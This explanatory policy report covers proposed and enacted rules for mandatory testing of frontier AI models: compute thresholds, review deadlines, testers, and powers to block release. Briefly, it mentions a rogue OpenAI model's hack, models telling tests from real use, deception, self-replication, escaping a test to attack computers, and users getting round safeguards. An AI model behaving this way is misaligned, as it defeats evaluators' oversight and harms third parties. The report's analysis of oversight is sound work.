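# Mandatory testing of frontier AI models: thresholds, review deadlines, and who tests and approves

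## What a mandatory testing law has to decide

Mandatory testing of frontier AI models means a legal duty to check the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before their developers release them to the public or to customers. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute imposes that duty. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills in Congress that would create a testing regime. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also published designs. The proposals differ on which models to cover and who does the testing, and most sharply on whether anyone in government can block a release.

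### Frontier models and how a law picks them out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing text or code, producing images or operating a computer. Developers build these models by deep learning, in which a network of simple processing units adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, as it works through very large amounts of data. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts.

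A mandatory testing law needs a rule for deciding which models must be tested (the "covered models"), because a list of named models would be out of date within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among its examples of frontier models as of March 2025, and both are now well behind the best.

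One kind of rule, a compute threshold, applies the law to any model whose training used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. FLOP here is a total. Policy papers sometimes confuse it with operations per second, which measure how fast a chip runs. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models at 10^25 FLOP and above. California and New York start at 10^26, a hundred trillion trillion operations, as does the draft federal bill that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses. The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above the higher threshold and around fifteen were between the two.

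A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before training starts. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a far-reaching safety bill in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". The measure is also becoming less reliable, because improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation during use, as Bengio and colleagues found.

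A capability threshold bases the testing duty directly on what a model can do, so the duty applies once the model reaches a measured level of skill, for example in cyberattack or biology. This is circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that lawmakers keep a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold number.

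### What testers look for

Four kinds of ability get most of the attention in pre-deployment testing.

The worry about biological weapons is that a model would bring a novice closer to a working pathogen than a textbook and a search engine would. One way to test for this is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 multiple developers were saying their evaluations no longer ruled out "high" biological misuse risks. A law has to say whether a model is held back when tests fail to rule out a danger, or only when they find one.

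Cyberattack tests are easier to interpret, because code that exploits a flaw either works or it doesn't. Testers have the model look for weaknesses in software and use them to break in. In one competition described by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own.

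Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Testers look for abilities that could lead to this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the abilities that campaigns for AI "red lines" single out. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems could not yet pose this risk, but they used evidence published before December 2025. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill unveiled in July, after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

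The remaining concern is whether a model can do enough of AI researchers' own work to help build its successors faster. A law about release is poorly suited to this concern, because a company can get the full speedup, and run the full risk, by using the model in-house without releasing it.

Testers also examine safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users and limiting who gets access. A model with a dangerous ability may still be fit for release if its safeguards work, so testers spend much of their effort trying to get round them. Bengio and colleagues found that such attacks have become harder, though users can still sometimes extract harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Using several layers of safeguards helps. Users can more easily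 remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall these models after release, so the last useful check is the one before release.

None of these tests is as reliable as a car crash test. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in use. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which affects how much legal weight it should carry.

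### Testing, reporting and refusing

People who call for mandatory testing can mean at least three different things by it.

A testing duty can require a developer to run evaluations and nothing more. The evaluation duty in the EU's AI Act works this way, and it lets the developer do the work itself or bring in outsiders.

Under a duty to show results, the developer gives a public body the test findings or the model itself. Officials then know before release what the model can do, and can warn hospitals or banks to patch their software. If the law requires nothing more, the developer can still release the model on the day it planned.

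A power to refuse release is the strongest of the three, and it comes in two forms. Approval regulation bars anyone from selling the product until a regulator approves it, so a slow agency holds up the release. A power to object lets the developer go ahead unless the government steps in, even if the agency has not responded. Some proposals add a power to recall a model after release, but this does little good once an open-weight model is on thousands of private machines.

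These duties and powers can exist separately. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, which forced them out of public access, though no federal statute had required anyone to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment, while the government can under Anthropic's.

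### The choices every design has to make

1. Which models the law covers. Besides picking a threshold, lawmakers have to settle whether an updated version of a tested model counts as a new one. With so much improvement now coming after the initial training, an exemption for updates could let a very different model through.

2. What starts the clock. It could be the end of training, the day the developer hands over a complete file, or a notice of planned release. One of the pending bills, the SAFE AI Act, would require testing before a company deploys a model even internally, and only a trigger that early reaches automated AI research.

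3. How long the clock runs. The voluntary federal programme allows up to 30 days. The law firm behind Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* suggests that this may be too long for companies fighting over market share and also too short for adequate testing, and there is no reason both can't be true. An open-ended review, with no binding date for a decision, avoids picking a number but leaves the developer unable to plan.

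4. What happens when time runs out. This is the deadline default. If the default is release, a short-staffed reviewer loses its say, and a developer may gain by being slow with documents. If the default is continued prohibition, the same short staffing keeps a possibly harmless model off the market. An extension sits in between, and becomes an open-ended review unless the law caps how many there can be.

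5. Who writes the standard. A public standard is a published rule, set or endorsed by a public body, that says what to test and what counts as passing. The main alternative is the company's own framework; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A standard can also be official and secret, like the classified cyber benchmark the US government uses. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good, though developers will also find it harder to train a model to pass.

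6. Who tests. In first-party testing the developer does it, with the best knowledge of the model and the most to lose from a bad result. In second-party testing it is the government, which in the United States mainly means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Third-party testing brings in an outside organisation, perhaps an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that a state designates for the job. During the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models, CSIS relates, industry objected that required outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

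7. Who pays. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Public money avoids that but ties the quality of testing to a budget that Congress may not provide. A levy on the industry is a third route, for instance through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision.

8. Who can stop a release, and who can overrule that decision. A cabinet secretary can act within a day, whereas a court is slower and harder to lean on. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues for mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, on the ground that a president acting in secret could hold back one company's model and wave through a favoured rival's.

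A weak answer to one question can undo a strong answer to another. Suppose Congress gives an agency a veto over releases, sets a 30-day deadline for review, allows release if the agency misses the deadline, and funds a dozen testers. If four companies submit models in the same month, the testers may not finish in time, and companies could then release their models after doing little more than notifying the agency.

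### From licensing proposals to transparency laws and back

The idea dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models and governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, according to the law firm Linklaters, imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Most state bills still use the order's compute threshold as their reference point.

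Support for regulation then weakened. Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation". The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and by the end of 2025 California and New York had passed disclosure laws that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Legislators in both states had at some stage also included mandatory outside evaluation, but they later removed it. CSIS sees this as a sign that such clauses are fragile once industry opposes them.

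Mythos changed the politics of testing after Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, soon spoke of an executive order under which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe", but the order that Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it launched the model more widely only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name. The Center is a progressive advocacy group critical of the administration, but Hashim and colleagues take a similar view, writing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise current practice.

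Congress moved more slowly. In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators had a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 29 September the White House instead published a voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI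 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### What US federal law requires today

US federal law does not require AI models to be tested before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI. In July 2026, the Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed required pre-release testing as something Congress "might consider". Congress has legislated on narrower matters. Steptoe's tracker of AI legislation (2026) lists as enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with sexually exploitative images published without consent.

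The June order does not fill the gap, because it expressly declines to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An order that imposed such a requirement might not have survived a legal challenge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) called it unclear what legal authority would let a president force developers through vetting, and Haug Partners likewise think it may take new legislation. Export controls have shown that the executive can restrict a model under existing powers, but they set no test for a developer to pass beforehand and no deadline for officials to decide.

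## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind propose

Congress has not made testing of frontier models compulsory, and the companies that a testing law would regulate have made their own proposals. OpenAI published a design for a federal testing law on 2 June 2026. Anthropic followed on 10 June, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a proposal in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to make testing compulsory. They disagree about who should run the tests and whether a bad result should be able to stop a release, and Anthropic's position on stopping releases has changed considerably since June.

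### OpenAI: a government test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and use both results to judge how risky the finished product is. It could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, as OpenAI says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments".

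OpenAI wants mandatory testing limited to the most capable systems, but gives no compute figure or other number to define them. It also wants thresholds for when an updated version needs a fresh evaluation. It is concerned about cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

OpenAI wants the statute to set a review deadline but doesn't propose a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The testing requirement would begin only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI doesn't say who would decide when that is. Congress could therefore delay the whole regime by underfunding CAISI.

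In addition to CAISI's test, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI-certified assessors would also periodically inspect the companies, including powerful models in internal use, which a test triggered by release would miss. OpenAI would also ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. If that ban applied to models released after a missed deadline, a developer with government customers would have some reason to let CAISI finish its test.

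The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the document "exceeds expectations a lot", though the details of implementation would matter. Fatima Faisal Khan analyzed those details clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology and concluded that "mandatory" here is close to advisory. A developer that releases a model against CAISI's warning faces only bad publicity and a possible lawsuit. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because damages can't reverse an engineered epidemic. In Khan's view, automatic release makes this worse, since it weakens the requirement most when CAISI is most overloaded. Khan would either fund CAISI according to the number of evaluations it has to do or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension.

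In its defence, OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and shouldn't depend on a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that keeping a lone government censor out of the release decision is a legitimate aim. Khan's proposed extension seems compatible with that aim, so OpenAI could accept it without giving up its principle. A few more weeks of testing gives nobody a veto, provided the law caps the number of extensions.

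Khan points out that no agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that the methods for cyber and weapons risks are also unsettled. Better drafting would not supply these methods, which OpenAI would have CAISI work out later with the companies it measures. Several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which is not defined. Khan cites the precedent of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, that law still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

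OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is "in place". That could mean enacted or working, and the two may be years apart. If state laws stop applying at enactment, Khan warns, there would be no working replacement in the meantime. OpenAI says it is offering principles and a phased build, not a finished statute. That is a fair answer to complaints about missing detail, but it doesn't settle when the state laws should stop applying.

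Khan also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could do the assessments, probably sooner and without having to please a client. An early House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks this would cover the computing, which is cheap compared with training a model, but that it would be harder to hire experts whom the companies also want.

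### What OpenAI added in September

OpenAI was more urgent by 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based regulation before it adjourned. Some of the requests went beyond the June text. Developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates people's intentions or the limits they set, and show that their safeguards work. They would also have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breached during development or testing.

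Lehane also wanted shared international standards for when development should slow or stop. In the meantime, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to designate independent assessors, and admitted that it had earlier declined to endorse some of them. This was a shift of emphasis from July, when OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that no state could fully replicate the federal government's expertise and access.

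*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) wrongly lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane's essay describes the gate as a measure OpenAI had itself adopted for its Astra model, before wider use inside the company. A legally required gate would have been the first requirement in any of OpenAI's proposals that could block a release. Lehane did not ask for the government to have that power, though the essay promised support for serious bills that OpenAI would have designed differently.

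### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a law covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's, but the financial tests would exempt smaller companies, such as a start-up with a model above the threshold, $400 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall over time and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

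Covered developers would test their own models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could make those risks worse. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of whether the report's reasoning is sound, whether the redactions were justified and whether the evaluator disagrees with the company about the level of risk. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

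Anthropic's framework sets no review deadline because a release doesn't have to wait for the evaluator. The developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's testing and behaviour, when it deploys a model that is materially more capable in one of the risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards. It also publishes a wider risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator reviews the latest one, so a verdict on a new model could arrive after the public has the model. This is closer to auditing a company's accounts than to certifying an aircraft. But according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published alongside the framework that he wanted frontier models to face rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, with release "blocked or reversed" if they fell short.

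The framework's answer to a dangerous model is an agency that can act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment, or the independent evaluation, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards active.

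The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency, which they can combine. Under the court-enforcement option, the agency would have to sue for a remedy. If a catastrophe is imminent, the law could permit a provisional order, which would lapse and allow release unless a court upheld it within a set period. This is the closest the framework comes to setting a default outcome for a missed deadline.

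Another of the restraints, "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose officials learn from classified sources that a model would be a real help to a foreign weapons programme, but the developer and the evaluator have both rated the danger low. A wrong rating is not one of the violations, so to act, the officials would have to show that the evaluator had a conflict of interest, was unqualified or was rushed.

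Much therefore depends on the evaluator, but Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry "does not yet exist" and that companies may shop for the most lenient firm. Its remedies include public ratings of evaluators, random assignment in high-stakes cases and a common industry fund to pay them. It also says a government evaluator could eventually take over the job. These ideas are sensible, but the framework presents them only as things to explore. Without them, the fourth violation depends on an evaluator that the company chose and probably paid.

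Anthropic was firmer on state law, saying that Congress should not override it unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. A shorter summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for any override to be "surgical".

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill is better described as a light selection of those proposals.

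The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce.

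"Imminent" is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because pre-release tests measure what a model would let somebody do and rarely show that a particular person is about to do it. If tests found that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, the risk might well count as significant under the June framework but not as imminent. Several developers have reported that their tests could not rule out such help, which would be even weaker evidence of an imminent risk.

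Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, and found it weaker on evaluators as well as on blocking. The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

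A judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim argued that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, thought that a law overriding the states should at least create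 a federal system that can evolve.

Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Anthropic also had reason to fear an agency with broad discretion, since the government had used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's verdict that the company worried more about rules enforced against itself than about rules enforced against everyone. But the June framework already contained milder protections against favouritism: equal treatment of models with equal capabilities and a fast route to judicial review. The draft's thresholds go well beyond what is needed to address that fear.

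Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Amodei's November plan

The next proposal, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came on 30 November and went far in the opposite direction. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. *Part 2* turned this into principles for legislation, while still rejecting a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

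Amodei proposes that government agencies, or third parties they license, run mandatory tests, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block commercial releases, as well as internal training and deployment, if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei still fears arbitrary government, but his remedy is now a defined administrative process rather than the unusually demanding court case in the October draft.

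| | June framework | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Developer, plus an independent evaluator; licensing an option | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Government agencies or third parties they license |
| Ground for stopping a model | Any of four violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set levels of harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
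| Who decides | An agency, or a court if the agency has to sue | A federal court | The government, under a defined process |
| What it can stop | Deployment; in extreme cases, use of models already out | Release or use | Release, internal deployment and training |
| State laws | Displaced only by an equally strong federal regime | Frontier AI laws displaced | Mostly free to go further than federal law |

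The plan adds duties that begin before release. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work within the companies with "roughly employee-like access". In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the technology blogger Parekh (2026) compares this arrangement to bank supervisors' on-site examiners.

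Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Unlike a review deadline, this waiting period wouldn't require a regulator to decide anything by the end of it, and it wouldn't by itself delay a release. It would give people time to study a new model before it is used to improve the next one, which a test triggered by release could not do.

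Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which safety and security work can still use the new model. It has also delayed the start of training its next model from November until at least January. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. A company can consistently support a longer legal wait than it adopts voluntarily, because US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. One that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead, whereas a rule binding all of them would put each at much less of a disadvantage relative to its rivals.

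The last principle deals with the pace of the whole industry. In September Amodei suggested either capping the computation that companies may use for capabilities research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second method, with a qualified agency in charge, because a company can then earn permission by making its models safer. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a training run even if there were no imminent risk. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's draft bill had required an imminent risk before anything could be stopped.

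Khan's complaint about measurement applies at least as strongly here as to OpenAI. Both the waiting period and the thresholds require someone to judge whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one, and a company has a strong incentive to argue that its new model isn't.

Some people outside the AI safety community object that any delay helps China. Amodei responds that domestic rules should be paired with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on remote Chinese use of data centres, and better protection against the theft of weights. This answer is coherent, but it makes a testing law depend on a second set of policies that could fail separately. The politics are also uncertain. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

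OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay within hours. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would rise only as safeguards are shown to work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing the limits. The two companies now describe the danger in similar terms but still disagree sharply on whether an official should be able to stop them.

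### Hassabis: a standards body that the industry pays for

In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body with government backing. It would be a self-regulatory organisation like the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. With industry funding, the body could pay higher salaries than a government office can, and because it would be close to the companies, it could revise its tests faster than an agency can revise a regulation.

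How much such a body could do about a dangerous model depends on whether the government requires companies to join. If membership is voluntary, a company that dislikes a test result can leave. Federal law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA. A similar law requiring membership to sell a frontier model would make the body's refusal close to a government veto, although private staff would make the decision.

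The companies have since moved towards common standards, mostly voluntary ones. In his September essay, Lehane committed OpenAI to working with other laboratories on standards "with or without government support", starting with how companies monitor their own models. Amodei called for a slower pace that month, and Hassabis was among the executives who endorsed the call within hours. Later in September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which is also voluntary.

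In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei objects to relying on a voluntary body alone because even if most companies operate safely, one that doesn't could endanger everyone. Lehane also says that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them, so neither rival would accept a purely voluntary body as enough.

Compulsory membership prevents defection but doesn't settle who writes the tests. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint could produce what is in effect an industry regime, because its neutral statute would rest on benchmarks written by industry. That concern applies more directly to a body the companies pay for. Pooling the money would keep any single company from punishing an examiner it dislikes, but the members would still share an interest in tests they can pass. A government supervisor would need enough expertise of its own to notice when a test had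 become too easy, which brings back the staffing problem that private funding was supposed to solve.

### Do the incumbents gain?

All of these plans come from companies that already lead the market, and critics suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their position. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios expected new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Stanciuc responded to OpenAI's September requests by saying that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier.

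Lehane replies that the rules should reach only the handful of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, and that public standards would reduce the power those laboratories now have to write their own. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests set numerical limits on which companies would be covered. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI can afford an evaluator, and most start-ups would fall well below Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI has published no threshold, so its assurance that the rules would reach only a few laboratories is hard to check.

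Exempting small companies carries a risk because cheap models can also be dangerous, and a more generous exemption lets more of them through. The charge of self-interest is also stronger when it is aimed at what the companies leave out. OpenAI's design contains no veto, and Anthropic's October draft had one that the government could hardly ever use. A large developer gains more from these terms than from a filing requirement that inconveniences a smaller rival.

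## What laws and bills require

US laws on frontier models require less than either OpenAI or Anthropic has asked Congress to mandate. California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe their testing publicly and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require an outside audit, but none of the three laws makes a developer hand over a model before release. The EU requires developers to test their own models. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary shut down a dangerous model but would not require a government test beforehand. A rival Senate bill would create such a test but would not set a standard for passing it.

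### Three state laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, take effect at the start of 2027. All three use the 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

A developer of that size has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. It must also publish a transparency report for each new model that covers its risk assessments. The report can come out on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see it beforehand.

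The California and New York laws require testing only indirectly. A company must follow the framework it publishes, so if it promises there to test for help with biological weapons, it has to do so. But the company decides what to promise. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's financial services department can write some rules of its own, though Bullock doubts that it could regulate Californian software companies with much precision.

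Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Fines go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are well defined for company accounts, but frontier AI has few, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. The company also pays the auditor, so Bullock expects the same race to the bottom as under Anthropic's leaked bill.

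Two other California measures concern who is qualified to check AI models. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. Neither determines which models must be checked.

### The EU's testing duty

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models and able to do harm on a European scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

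The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the model's size and how many businesses use it. Unlike the three state laws, the EU's rules therefore provide a way to deal with a small but dangerous model.

The developer of a designated or presumed model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Unlike the state laws, the Act requires testing regardless of what the company's own framework promises. But it sets no review period, and the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice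 also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access, including to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it has no power to approve models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

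Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a company's own research. It excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. If an unreleased model breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's computers, the developer can argue that this happened during testing, so the Act does not cover it and only ordinary computer-crime law applies.

The text of the Act supports two replies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. Neither reply is conclusive, because a developer that thought it had sealed off the test would say that it never meant to test in the real world, and the duty may not apply at all if the exclusion takes precedence. The exclusion covers only the period before a model is on the market, so the developer's position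 looks much weaker if the model was already there.

### The FRONTIER Act: audits and an off switch

The most detailed federal bill began as a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have copied much of the states' disclosure rules into federal law and required large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. Government testing would have stayed voluntary. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but noted that a developer might comply by hiring an assessor and then ignoring its advice.

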